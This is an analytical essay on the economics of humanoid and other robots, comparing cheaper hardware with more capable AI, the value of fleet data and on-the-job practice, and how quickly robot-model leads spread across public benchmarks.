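Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, regards customers' willingness to pay as the real test of a product, according to Business Case Weekly's *Unitree*. Selling to university laboratories, an easy market, made the company profitable enough to go public in August 2026 and raise about $900 million, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported. Those sales did not make its robots capable of factory work, but Unitree can now afford to wait for robotics' "ChatGPT moment", which Wang thinks is still years away.

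## Whether cheaper robots matter more than more capable ones

Some customers already pay for a robot's work without buying the robot. Techstrong IT reports that the logistics company GXO pays Agility for its humanoid, Digit, as a service. Agility puts the cost of a Digit at $10 to $25 an hour, according to *Agility's Digits humanoid robots fetch and carry bins*, while an entry-level job at a car-parts factory that uses the robots pays $20. The factory has no reason to care whether the hourly cost is low because the robot is cheap or because it is more capable.

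That makes the cost of an hour's work a fair way to compare price with capability:

cost per productive hour = (price ÷ life + yearly service) ÷ (scheduled hours × share of time working) + supervision per productive hour

The robot's life is measured in years, and its scheduled hours are per year. A productive hour is one the robot spends working rather than cooling down, charging or waiting for repair. A lower price reduces the hardware cost, which is everything before the plus sign, while better AI mostly reduces supervision.

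### The G1 as a warehouse worker

Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated the cost of using a G1 for one of Digit's jobs, lifting totes off small mobile robots and putting them on a conveyor. A person doing this spends much of the time waiting for the other machines, so the robot doesn't have to be fast. Digit moved 66 totes an hour in a conference demonstration, about one every 55 seconds. At GXO the totes weigh 2 to 4 kg, which a G1 can lift, and a robot that misses one can try again. Companies using G1s for similar work told the analysts that the robots keep up with Digit.

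The analysts assumed that a person controls each robot remotely and constantly, over two shifts a day. They also assumed that the robot is worthless after two years and that a service contract costs 15% of its price, compared with the 5 to 10% typical in industry. The G1 works 50 to 67% of the time because it has to cool down. The resulting cost was below $30 an hour, the figure they used for human labor.

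A rough calculation needs three more assumptions, all illustrative: 4,000 scheduled hours a year, an operator who costs $10 an hour, and an annual service charge. At a price of $27,300, the robot then costs about $17,750 a year, including service.

| Share of time working | Robot | Operator | Total per productive hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | $6.70 | $15.00 | $21.70 |
| Half | $8.90 | $20.00 | $28.90 |
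| One third | $13.30 | $30.00 | $43.30 |

The bottom row matters because Knuhtsen gave Schneider working times of a third to a half. On those figures, the robot beats a $30 worker only at the top of the range.

A well-run site could reduce the total from $28.90 to $18.90 without any improvement in the AI. While one robot cools, its operator could switch to another, so two robots that each work half the time would need only one operator.

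The operator's pay makes at least as much difference. Chinese companies pay people who record robot training data 21 to 26 yuan an hour, or $3 to $4, according to *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, so $10 is plausible for an operator abroad. If the operator earned $20 an hour instead, the total in the middle row would be about $49. A robot that needs its own operator all day can save money only if the operator earns much less than the worker the robot replaces. The case for the G1 is therefore partly a case for moving warehouse work to lower-wage countries.

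### When a lower price saves more than better AI

For a G1 that works half the time, halving the price would save about $4.40 per productive hour, assuming the service charge falls too. Better AI that let one operator look after five robots would save $16. The next table applies the same assumptions to other prices and levels of supervision.

| Robots per operator | $13,650 robot | $27,300 robot | $100,000 robot |
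|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24.40 | $28.90 | $52.50 |
| 2 | $14.40 | $18.90 | $42.50 |
| 5 | $8.40 | $12.90 | $36.50 |
| 50 | $4.80 | $9.30 | $32.90 |

Autonomy is worth more while people supervise closely, and the hardware price is worth more once they don't. Halving the price saves as much as doubling the number of robots per operator when

robots per operator = operator's hourly cost × scheduled hours ÷ yearly cost of one robot

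For the G1, the crossover is 10 × 4,000 ÷ 17,750, or about 2.3 robots per operator. The share of time spent working cancels out. If an operator cost $20 an hour, the crossover would be 4.5 robots. For a $100,000 robot, the crossover is below one, so its maker would gain more from halving the price even if every robot had its own operator.

This explains some of the disagreement among people who work in robotics. Edwards (2026), in *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop*, argues that the main barrier is cost rather than AI, and expects Tesla to lead because it knows how to manufacture. He co-founded Plus One Robotics, which sells systems for helping robots remotely, and he thinks one person can supervise 50 or more robots. At that ratio, supervision in the G1 example costs 40 cents per productive hour.

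*Humanoid Robots*, an essay that also appeared in the newsletter General Robots, reaches a similar result. It assumes a $60,000 robot that lasts three years, so hardware accounts for $20,000 of the $26,000 yearly cost. Supervision accounts for only $2,000, because the essay assumes that managing 20 robots on site takes a tenth of one employee's time. But a robot that needs so little attention is already very capable. Price will matter most in any estimate that starts from this assumption, because it treats the hardest part of the AI problem as solved.

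The table also partly supports Ciminelli's example of a $30,000 Unitree against a $100,000 American robot. He told Schneider that the Unitree would have 80% of the capability. A G1 with a full-time operator costs $28.90 per productive hour, while a $100,000 robot that never needed help would cost $32.50.

The more expensive robot could still be the better buy if it lasted longer. If it lasted five years and needed one operator for every five robots, it would cost $21.50. Even if it lasted only two years, a robot that needed one operator for every five could sell for about $76,000, nearly three times the price of a G1, and match the cost of a G1 with a full-time operator.

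Schneider asked about a premium of only 20%. For a G1, that would add about $1.80 per productive hour, and better AI would pay for it by saving the operator 9% of the work. Ciminelli's answer is much weaker for a premium that small. A maker that could put the same AI in a cheap body would beat both.

Making a robot more capable can also make it more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *Where Does a Robot Think* explains that the size of a robot's model depends on what an affordable onboard computer can run quickly enough. The leading robot models therefore mostly have between 5 and 14 billion parameters, while the largest language models have trillions. A better computer that added $5,000 to the G1's price would add about $1.60 to the cost of each productive hour. That would be good value if the computer saved a full-time operator a tenth of the work, but not if the robot already shared its operator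 with 50 others.

### How much help robots need now

Published tests suggest that many robots still need close supervision. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four models that anyone can download, including Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, on the same robot arm. The arm moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The operator did not know which model was running and could intervene only by stopping the robot for safety, which happened in 2 to 4% of runs with the three better models and 19% with the worst. These rates understate the help a business would need, because they leave out items that the robot dropped outside the bins.

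*Introducing PhAIL*, which announced the project's first results in March, compared the arm with a person doing the same job.

| Method | Items per hour |
|---|---|
| Person working by hand | 1,331 |
| Person controlling the robot arm | 330 |
| Best model controlling the robot arm | 64 |

The best model ran for about four minutes between failures or requests for help. If each interruption took a minute to fix, one person could keep at most four or five robots running, and fewer whenever two stopped at once.

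The middle row helps to separate the effect of the hardware from that of the AI. A person operating the arm remotely was four times slower than a person working by hand, and a model operating it was about five times slower again. The hardware and the AI therefore slowed this job by similar amounts. Arkhangelskiy later put the best model at about seven times slower than the remote operator, using a measure that also penalized failures.

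Using the G1's hourly costs in place of the arm's gives an estimate of what a customer would pay to move each item. A worker who costs $20 an hour moves an item by hand for 1.5 cents. A remotely controlled robot would cost about 9 cents per item, and a robot using the best model would cost 14 cents even if nobody supervised it. For a price cut alone to bring the model-controlled robot's cost per item down to the worker's, the robot would have to sell for just under $3,000. If the model were as fast as the remote operator, the cost would fall to 2.7 cents, which is still more than the worker's. Halving the robot's price as well would bring it to 1.3 cents, but halving the price without the gain in speed would not be enough.

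These results come from one job, and the models were trained with standard recipes on only about 13 hours of demonstrations. The tests included no closed models, such as GEN-1.5, and a model can in principle learn to work faster than the people who trained it. The figures are a better guide to how well downloadable models perform than to what the best labs can do.

Moving totes is easier. Siemens' *Robotics & Embodied AI* describes a wheeled robot from the company Humanoid that moved totes from a stack to a conveyor at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. It moved 60 an hour, close to Digit's rate, and ran by itself for more than 30 minutes at a time. That is a small part of a shift, but if the robot can keep it up all day, one person could look after many such robots, and the G1's low price would no longer make up for the cost of its full-time operator.

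### Mistakes and slow work

The formula leaves out the damage a robot does when it fails, which adds

cost of mistakes per productive hour = attempts per hour × failure rate × cost of each mistake

Where a robot's mistakes stop a production line, reliability is worth far more than any possible reduction in price. A robot that attempts 66 totes an hour and succeeds 99% of the time makes about two mistakes every three hours. If someone can fix each mistake for $2, mistakes add $1.30 to the cost of each productive hour. If each one stops a production line and costs $500, they add $330, and the customer would lose money even if the robot were free. At 99.9%, mistakes would still cost $33 an hour, more than the worker does.

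*Where Autonomy Works*, an early 2026 assessment by Epoch AI, cites roboticists who said that robots in some warehouses pick and move items with over 99% success, and possibly 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, works at close to human speed and calls for help when it cannot handle an item. A robot that reliably recognizes when it is stuck doesn't need a person watching it.

Epoch AI found that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, but thinks speed is not the main obstacle because a robot can work 20 hours a day. This is a good argument for robots that work without an operator, since longer hours spread the purchase price over more work. The argument is much weaker for remotely controlled robots, because the operator must be paid the same amount for every extra hour.

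Customers also compare humanoids with specialized machines. In parcel sorting, Edwards reports, the best humanoid demonstrations reach about 1,000 picks an hour, while specialized robots manage between 1,300 and nearly 3,000. To be worth buying for sorting alone, a humanoid would have to cost about a third as much per hour as the fastest of these machines. The comparison, which Edwards uses to argue that humanoids are too expensive, is equally strong evidence that they are too slow.

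### Permission to work near people

McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* ranks the obstacles to wide use differently, with safety first, followed by working time, dexterity and cost. Without safety approval, a robot has to stay in a controlled area, however cheap it is. Digit worked in partly separate areas even in its trials at Amazon, and the international standard for humanoids, ISO 25785-1, was still in development when McKinsey wrote. Working time came second because most humanoids ran for only 2 to 4 hours on a charge, while a shift lasts 8 to 12.

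According to McKinsey, humanoid prototypes typically cost $150,000 to $500,000, and that would have to fall to $20,000 to $50,000 for them to compete with people across mainstream industries. Unitree's G1 already sells in that range, yet the company placed at most a few hundred humanoids in industrial work in 2025. This is fairly strong evidence that a low price isn't enough. McKinsey says Unitree's humanoids have limited safety features and can carry very little, and improving either could make them more expensive.

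Brooks also thinks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that two-legged robots are not yet safe to be near while they walk. A wheeled base would avoid many falls, so a maker might get approval sooner by changing the body than by improving the AI.

### Jobs that a cheap robot cannot do

Ciminelli's comparison depends heavily on what "80% of the capability" means. If the robot works at 80% of the speed, each finished job costs a quarter more, which a large enough discount would cover. If it completes 80% of its attempts, a person has to deal with the other 20%. If it can do 80% of all jobs, it is useless to a customer who needs one of the others.

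There are still many tasks that robots can't do reliably. In early 2026, Epoch AI found that no robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer. A Berkeley robot could position the planks of a simple IKEA shelf, but a person had to drive the screws. Physical Intelligence's robots could turn a key in a lock, one of a set of difficult tasks on which they averaged about 52% success. Newer models have probably improved on some of these results. But Knuhtsen told Schneider that the G1's work so far involved nothing that requires a sense of force, such as plugging something in.

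A remote operator can sometimes supply the skill that a robot's model lacks. If the operator can do the job through the robot, a poor model only adds the operator's wages to the cost. If even a skilled operator can't do it, the robot probably needs better hands or sensors before a better model will help. Some customers can't allow remote control. Ciminelli gave the example of data centers, which are often cut off from outside networks, so a robot there has to work by itself.

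His solution is to build a special gripper and train a model for this one job, with extra safeguards in case it fails. He expected robots to begin connecting data-center cables before the end of 2026. According to Epoch AI, the battery maker CATL already uses humanoids to plug flexible cables into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. These robots may not need a general model, but they need a better one than a G1 uses to move boxes, and a lower price for the G1 would not make up for the difference.

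Brooks doubts that today's humanoids will ever learn real dexterity, however much money investors spend on training them. CATL's robots are evidence against the strongest version of his view. But if he is broadly right, companies with better models will find few new jobs for their robots, and cheap robots that carry boxes will make up most of the market.

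## Whether a larger fleet of robots produces better models

Even a cheap robot that only carries boxes could help its maker's research if recordings of its work, known as fleet data, improve the next model. If progress depends mainly on fleet data, the companies that manufacture in volume and sell early will also end up with the best models, and it will make little sense to ask whether manufacturing matters more than research. If a lab can get equally good data without deploying robots, it can leave manufacturing and early sales to others.

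### From deployment to a better model

A company deploys robots with a model that works fairly well, and the robots record camera footage, joint movements and whether the task succeeded. People review the failures and supply corrections, often by taking over a robot remotely. Engineers retrain the model on the corrections and the successful attempts, then send the new version to every robot, so correcting a mistake in one warehouse can improve the robots in all the others. Better robots attract more customers, whose robots record more data.

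Levine told Patel that he thinks less about when general robots will be finished than about when this "flywheel" will start. A company can start it sooner by choosing a narrower job. He also expects the people who work beside a robot to be good teachers, because they want it to succeed. His colleagues found while developing π0.5 that once the model was good enough, they could improve it just by standing next to the robot and telling it which cup or dish to pick up next.

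Patel objected that chatbots are already in wide use, yet their makers have no obvious flywheel of this kind. Levine replied that developers do study and correct chatbots' mistakes, and that robots' mistakes are easier to learn from. Anyone can see that a shirt is badly folded, but a chatbot's user may never find out that an answer was wrong. Levine's point is fair, but it also suggests that the hard part is turning recordings into improvements, which a bigger fleet doesn't do by itself.

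In *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race*, an essay for the investment firm a16z, Casado and Neuberger (2025) apply the loop to whole countries. They argue that the country with more robots gets more good data, which leads to more deployment, and that this threatens to make China's advantage "virtually insurmountable". Their evidence is that China passed the United States in robots per person in 2021, and Germany and Japan in 2024. But most of those robots are programmed factory arms, which repeat fixed movements and record little that a model could learn from. Fleet data also belongs to companies rather than countries, so Unitree can't train on AgiBot's recordings unless AgiBot shares them.

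### How much of a fleet's work is useful

Most of the hours a fleet works may add nothing to the model. A rough way to count the useful ones is

useful hours = robots × hours worked × share doing relevant work × share the company may use × share that is new

A large fleet of robots can produce less useful training data than a small team of people. If 10,000 humanoids each work ten hours a day, they work 100,000 hours in total. In the first half of 2026, about 18% of humanoid shipments went to factories and warehouses. Many of the rest performed or greeted visitors, and dancing teaches a robot little about picking up a box. If the fleet is split the same way, factories and warehouses account for 18,000 hours a day. If half the customers let the company use the recordings, 9,000 hours remain, and if one hour in a hundred contains something new, the fleet produces 90 useful hours a day. A hundred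 people recording with handheld grippers for five hours a day, in different homes and shops, would collect 500 hours, most of them new.

The last two shares in the robot example are guesses, but both are probably low. Recordings can reveal a manufacturer's products and methods, or the inside of someone's home, so some customers will refuse to share them. A robot in a data center that is cut off from outside networks can't send anything back. A customer may also allow its recordings to be used only to improve its own robots, not the shared model. Unitree's research customers often write their own software, so Unitree may learn very little from their experiments.

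The share of new material is low because, as itcanthink argued, most customers' robots work in nearly the same conditions every day. A company can raise all these shares by choosing varied customers and negotiating better contracts. That may do more to improve its models than doubling the number of robots.

### Data from other sources

Nie and colleagues explain that someone must run a robot or a simulator to produce a record of an action and its physical consequences. Recordings of people doing the same tasks are a partial substitute.

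| Source | What each hour requires | Example of volume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A robot and an operator | Robbyant: 20,000 hours | Often repeats a few tasks and places |
| Handheld grippers | A person with a gripper and cameras | Xiaomi: over 100,000 hours | Doesn't show how a robot's arms behave |
| Video of people | A person with a camera | Dyna: over 1 million hours | No robot commands, and hands differ from grippers |
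| Simulation | Computing, and engineers to build the scenes | Limited mainly by computing | Friction and contact differ from reality |
| Robots' own practice | A robot, and someone to judge and reset | Up to 96 robots in one experiment | The model must already succeed sometimes |

The cheapest data sources are the largest, but a source's size is a poor guide to its importance. Xiaomi used its 100,000 hours of gripper recordings for the first stage of training. It also collected just over 7,200 hours on its own robots, which supplied 85% of the examples in the second stage, according to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*. The model had learned to handle objects from the gripper recordings, but it still had to learn to do so with a robot's arms and to follow ordinary instructions.

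A company doesn't need a large commercial fleet to collect 7,200 hours of data. If each robot records 2,000 hours a year, a dozen could collect that much in under four months. Public data already comes close to that volume. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a Meta project, combined 23 public datasets to get 6,692 hours of data that included the robot's actions, some of it simulated.

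Money isn't an obvious barrier either. At the previous section's estimate of $28.90 per productive hour for a G1 with its own operator, 100,000 hours of teleoperation would take 50 robots one year and cost about $2.9 million. A million hours would cost $29 million, which a lab valued at billions could afford. Xiaomi calls teleoperation slow and costly, and the true cost would be higher than this estimate, which leaves out the work of moving robots between hundreds of homes and workplaces to make the data varied. A fleet at customers' sites has an advantage because the customers supply the places and the tasks.

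Some companies now build robot models from data that has little to do with robots. Black Forest Labs, best known for image generation, built *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) on a model trained mostly on video, with some images and sound. *FLUX 3 Action* has 7 billion parameters and achieved the best success rate on Nvidia's RoboLab-120 leaderboard. The video-generation company Runway took a similar approach with *Praxis-1*. Neither company has a fleet of robots working for customers. These models are strong evidence that a company can enter robotics research without selling robots first, although a high place on a leaderboard doesn't show that a model is ready for a factory.

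General AI models may also replace some of the people who teleoperate robots to produce training data. In *CAPEX* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled two robot arms that put toy bread and corn on a plate. Researchers used the successful attempts to train a smaller model, which then succeeded in 20 of 21 attempts. The task was easy and a person still had to label the results, but nobody had to teleoperate the arms.

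### What robots gain from practice

A robot's own attempts have one advantage over all these sources, because they show the mistakes that its current model makes. In *π∗0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence combined demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and people's corrections. The obvious difficulty is that a failed attempt may contain many good movements and a successful one may contain several bad ones. The researchers therefore trained a second model, called a value function, to predict from each moment how well the attempt would turn out. Every action then gets a score:

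advantage = how well things went after the action − how well the value function expected them to go

The robot's model learns from all the recordings, with each action labeled as high or low advantage. When the robot works, the software always prompts the model for high-advantage actions. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry, this method more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

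That gain came from repeated rounds of collection and retraining, which can be slow. In *Learning While Deploying*, AgiBot researchers Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead updated the model continuously, using 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, from restocking groceries to brewing tea and mixing cocktails. All the robots shared one model, which improved as their results came in and reached an average success rate of 95%. The largest gains were on tasks that took three to five minutes. The process typically needed only a few hours of robot time, so a company doesn't need thousands of robots to benefit from practice.

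The most direct evidence on fleet size comes from *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), an experiment with up to 96 AgiBot robots on five tasks: arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, charging a phone, assembling a stool and packing a phone with its accessories. For each task, the researchers trained a model first on demonstrations and then on corrections from people. After that, people only reset the scene and judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

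To learn from a failure, the software took up to three seconds of recording from just before the attempt ended. It then searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for moments when the scene and the arms looked most similar, and trained the model more often on what the robots did next in those attempts. The final tests used two robots that had taken no part in the training, with 120 attempts per task.

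| What the model had learned from | Average success over five tasks |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 36.3% |
| Demonstrations and corrections | 81.0% |
| The same, plus the fleet's own successes | 97.3% |
| Human teleoperators, for comparison | 80.6% |

The corrections accounted for most of the improvement in percentage points, but practice removed 86% of the failures that remained. Practice also let the robots outperform the people who might otherwise have taught them, so more demonstrations of the same quality would probably not have achieved this.

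Practice with more robots produced better models. On phone packaging, which takes two to three minutes, the model started with a success rate of 79.2%. Practice with 16 robots raised it to 86.7%, and practice with 96 raised it to 98.3%. Practice with only eight robots made the model worse, both on this task and on stool assembly. The researchers suggest that a small fleet may not produce enough varied successes to learn from.

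But each robot practised for the same length of time, so the 96 robots also produced about six times as much data as the 16. The experiment can't show whether 16 robots would have done as well with six times as much practice. Some evidence suggests that variety between robots matters. When researchers trained a model on corrections from a single robot, it sometimes did worse on other robots, perhaps because it had learned the quirks of one machine and one operator. This is a reason to use several robots, but it doesn't show that a company needs tens of thousands.

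The results also allow a rough estimate of how large a fleet one job needs. On phone packaging, failures fell from 16 in 120 attempts to two in 120 as the data increased sixfold. Each doubling of the data therefore removed a little over half of the failures, compared with about a fifth in Xiaomi's tests of general skill in unfamiliar rooms. If the phone-packaging trend continued, about 1,100 robots practising for the same length of time would reach a 99.9% success rate, though two failures are far too few for a reliable forecast. AgiBot ships that many robots in about three weeks, all of them humanoids, so several companies could assemble a large enough fleet for a given job. Beyond that, extra robots would help mainly if they did something different.

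Neither AgiBot experiment tested whether practice on some tasks made the model better at others, as it would have to for the loop to produce a general-purpose robot. Both also relied on people in ways that become expensive at scale. If 96 robots packed phones without a break, people would have to reset the scene 2,000 to 2,900 times an hour. The clearest advantage of practising on the job may be that a company with real customers doesn't have to pay for most of its resets, because the next box arrives on the production line anyway.

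### When data protects a leader

Even if fleet data improves models, a lead in data may not last. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright argue in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (2020) that customer data protects a company when it adds a lot to the product's value, stays useful for a long time and is hard for rivals to buy or copy. Additional data must also remain valuable after the company has collected a great deal.

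A smart thermostat fails the last condition because it needs only a few days to learn when a household likes the heating on. A rival can collect enough data almost immediately. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, is in a better position because its system has to recognize rare and dangerous situations, which take a huge amount of driving to encounter.

Robots could resemble either, depending on the job. Nie and colleagues propose a formula, as a hypothesis they have yet to test:

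expected error = *E* + *A* × *X*^(−*α*)

Here *X* is the robot's useful experience, *E* is the error that no amount of experience removes, and *A* and *α* are constants. Only experience that the robot can still apply to a new situation counts towards *X*, so two robots with the same number of recordings can have very different values of *X*. As the leader and its rivals gain experience, their errors all approach *E*, and the leader's advantage shrinks.

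Whether customers will pay for the remaining advantage depends on how much a mistake costs them. Suppose a leader has ten times as much data as its rival, and each doubling of data removes a fifth of failures, as in Xiaomi's tests. The leader would fail a little under half as often. If the rival's robot attempts 66 totes an hour and fails 2% of the time, the leader's robot makes about 0.7 fewer mistakes an hour. If a mistake costs $2 to fix, this saves the customer $1.38 an hour, which the rival could match by cutting about $4,200 from the price of a G1. If each mistake stops a production line and costs $500, the customer saves $345 an hour, which no discount could match.

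The evidence on the other conditions is also mixed. A redesigned hand makes old recordings less useful, and rivals can buy data from contractors or collect it with grippers. In *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023), Hagiu and Wright distinguish between using one customer's data to improve the product for everyone and using it to improve the product only for that customer. Robots can learn in both ways. A robot that has learned the layout and products of one warehouse is harder to replace there, even if its maker is small. This helps the company keep its existing contracts, but it doesn't give the largest fleet an advantage in winning new ones.

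### Tesla, Waymo and the test of driverless cars

Tesla and Waymo have already tested two approaches to fleet data in cars. Tesla sells cars that collect data while their owners drive them. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs a much smaller fleet of its own.

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Cars on the road | Several million | About 2,500 in late 2025 |
| Main sensors | Cameras | Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers |
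| Usual driver | The owner, often with software assistance | Software |
| Driverless taxis | Opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car; some rides without one from January 2026 | Open to the public since 2020; hundreds of thousands of rides a week by early 2026 |

Tesla had over a thousand times as many cars as Waymo, yet Waymo opened a driverless service years earlier and still had a far larger one in early 2026. This is good evidence that the biggest fleet doesn't automatically produce the best model. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, because Waymo also used more sensors and detailed maps, and limited its service to areas it had prepared. Tesla is trying to build a system that can drive almost anywhere with cheaper equipment, and its data may become more valuable as the service spreads.

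The two fleets also collect different data. Tesla records how competent people drive, while Waymo records what happens when its software has to handle a situation alone. Tesla sees some of its software's mistakes when owners take over, but owners may intervene before it is clear what the software would have done.

Most robot makers start from a weaker position than Tesla did because, as Yang said, people will buy a car that can't drive itself, but few will buy a robot that can't work. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) points out that Tesla's drivers also produced its training data. Dream Labs sells access to a model for unfamiliar robots and presents it as the way around this problem.

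Levine thinks robots can learn from their mistakes more safely than self-driving cars can. He told Patel that nobody would let a teenager learn to drive alone, but many parents would let a child wash the dishes, because a broken plate is a small loss. A robot can likewise make a mistake, correct it and learn from both, whereas a car's mistakes may kill someone. This advantage is greater for robots that handle dishes or towels than for a heavy humanoid that might fall on somebody.

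### Amazon's million robots

Amazon has about a million robots, far more than any humanoid maker, and now wants to use their experience to train other robots, according to *Amazon ma już milion robotów* (Łysoń, 2026). Most of them move shelves, carts and packages in warehouses. Their best-known contribution to AI so far is DeepFleet, a model that directs their traffic and that Amazon expected to improve travel times by 10%, The Robot Report wrote. An improvement of that size saves a lot of money at Amazon's scale, but DeepFleet doesn't teach robots to pick up objects.

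In December 2026, Amazon introduced FAR-1, a robotics model with 62 billion parameters. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reported that the model was already running on 500 robots. If all 500 belong to Amazon, they are one in every 2,000 robots in its fleet.

The number gives little evidence of what the model does on those robots. Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) describes the model mainly as a foundation for perception. It identifies objects, estimates distances and predicts how a scene will change. Amazon intends developers to build navigation and handling systems on top of it. The model can give a short answer about a new camera image in under 200 milliseconds, which is slow for fine movements, so a faster controller probably handles them.

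FAR-1 is therefore evidence that Amazon can run a large model on hundreds of robots, but not yet that having a million robots made the model better. The most useful recordings for learning to handle goods probably come from the much smaller number of arms that pick items, such as Vulcan. Those arms handle an enormous variety of products, which may help Amazon's researchers more than the size of the fleet does.

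## How quickly knowledge spreads between robotics companies

A better model gives a company an advantage only until its rivals have one as good, and how long that takes depends on what they have to match. The leader of a public ranking can change within days, but one model that anyone can download has remained among the best on real robots for a year and a half.

### A model that rivals were slow to match

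That model is π0.5, which Physical Intelligence presented in April 2025. Outside groups were still testing it against newer downloadable models in the autumn of 2026. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 18 tasks with three types of two-armed robot. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five models the same 100 demonstrations per task, then 25 attempts. Arkhangelskiy measured how fast models moved items between bins.

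| Test on real robots | π0.5 | Best downloadable rival |
|---|---|---|
| PhAIL, speed relative to a remote operator | 13.8% | GR00T N1.6, 13.3% |
| RoboDojo, success rate | 12.8% | InternVLA-A1, 7.2% |
| RoboColosseum, Franka arm, success rate | 84% | MolmoAct2, 54% |
| RoboColosseum, low-cost SO-101 arm, success rate | 78% | GR00T N1.7, 82% |

The scores vary so much between tests mainly because the tasks differ. Skilled people controlling RoboDojo's robots completed every attempt, so the hardware was good enough for the tasks. π0.5 also led on RoboColosseum's two-armed robot, with 94%. Only Nvidia's GR00T matched π0.5 anywhere, and GR00T's small lead on the SO-101 arm could easily be due to chance.

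Developers' own tests have favored newer models more than outside tests have, so a company's claim to have caught up is weak evidence until someone else has checked it. Robbyant's model beat π0.5 in the company's January 2026 test, but when Nguyen and colleagues tested Robbyant's next version, it succeeded only about half as often as π0.5 on either single arm.

*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an essay on itcanthink, partly attributes π0.5's staying power to its training data, tens of thousands of hours of high-quality recordings from real robots. Many newer companies have not yet collected as much. This explanation is plausible because Physical Intelligence published the model and described its methods, so data is one of the few important things its rivals lacked. But rivals can also use π0.5 itself, so Physical Intelligence's lasting advantage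 is its ability to make the next model.

Even a large research lead may matter little on a narrow job. Arkhangelskiy also tested ACT, a method university researchers published in 2023, and found it about three quarters as fast as π0.5. But no model in RoboColosseum completed any of five tasks on Unitree's G1 humanoid, even after 100 demonstrations of each, so a company cannot yet get a useful humanoid just by downloading the best open models.

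### When others caught up

Physical Intelligence's papers give the clearest dates for measuring the delay between a new result and its spread.

| What was new | First shown | Weights released | Early outside match |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, one model for many robots | October 2024 | February 2025 | X-VLA, published in 2025, which did better in RoboDojo's simulation |
| π0.5, work in unfamiliar homes | April 2025 | September 2025 | Robbyant's own test, January 2026; GR00T N1.6 in PhAIL, May 2026 |
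| π∗0.6, learning from a robot's own practice | November 2025 | Absent from these public tests | AgiBot's practice experiments, 2026 |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Physical Intelligence kept the weights of each of its first two models private for three to five months. Rivals took roughly nine months to a little over a year to match its models. Those times are upper limits, since a rival may have been as good for some time before anyone ran the test. AgiBot's tasks also differed from Physical Intelligence's, so that comparison is inexact. Still, a delay of about a year is long enough to win some customers, but short compared with the time it takes to build a large factory and fill it.

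### Why rankings change faster

Leads on public rankings are much shorter. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) describes a network of seven universities that ranks models by having an evaluator choose a task and run two models one after the other, without knowing which is which. In June 2026, Nvidia's newest model led the ranking for two days before Spirit AI, a start-up from Hangzhou, passed it by 1,924 points to 1,881 (The Next Web, *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*). *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* (Feng, 2026) reported that Spirit AI called its model the first from China to top the ranking.

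If the points work like ordinary Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, Spirit's model would win about 56% of its comparisons with Nvidia's. RoboArena also marks scores as uncertain when a model has had few comparisons, and itcanthink noted that Spirit's score was one of these. That month, the maintainers announced that they had found evidence of manipulation and had changed their procedures (Pertsch, 2026, *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*). Some teams had volunteered to assess other models but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. The itcanthink essay does not name the teams.

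An earlier Spirit model shows how little one ranking may reveal. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 30 standard tasks on real robots. In January 2026 Spirit v1.5 had the best results on that test for simple picking, with 85%, and for general handling, with 68% (Chen, 2026, *RoboChallenge Annual Report*). Six months later it succeeded once in 180 attempts on RoboDojo's real robots. Harder tasks explain part of the drop. Another part may be that RoboDojo's researchers did the final training themselves, while Spirit AI's engineers probably know better how to get good results from their own model, a skill that others don't acquire by getting the weights.

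Close rivals are hard to tell apart even in careful tests. Arkhangelskiy calculates that detecting a five-point difference in success rate takes 600 to 1,500 paired attempts, while most published tests use 10 to 20 per model. When he moved the camera and the bins to the opposite side of the arm, GR00T's completion rate changed by 22 points, far more than the gap between GR00T and π0.5. The models' ranking also depends on the robot. Nguyen and colleagues found that agreement between the model rankings on their different robots was 0.24, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

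### The models that nobody else can test

The results of RoboDojo, PhAIL and RoboColosseum include no models from Tesla, Figure, 1X or Generalist, and they omit Physical Intelligence's π0.6 and π0.7. The gap between open robot models and the best closed ones is therefore unknown. Claims that open models have caught up rest mostly on comparisons among open models.

Outsiders can rent some closed models but can't download them. Nguyen and colleagues let three general AI models control robot arms and compared them with the specialized robot models in 901 trials. The general models got further with the task in 394 trials, the robot models got further in 265, and the rest were tied. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra finished 11 to 12 percentage points more of each task than their opponents, but Grok 4.7 finished about 8 points less. No system, open or closed, completed more than 13%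 of its attempts at any type of task.

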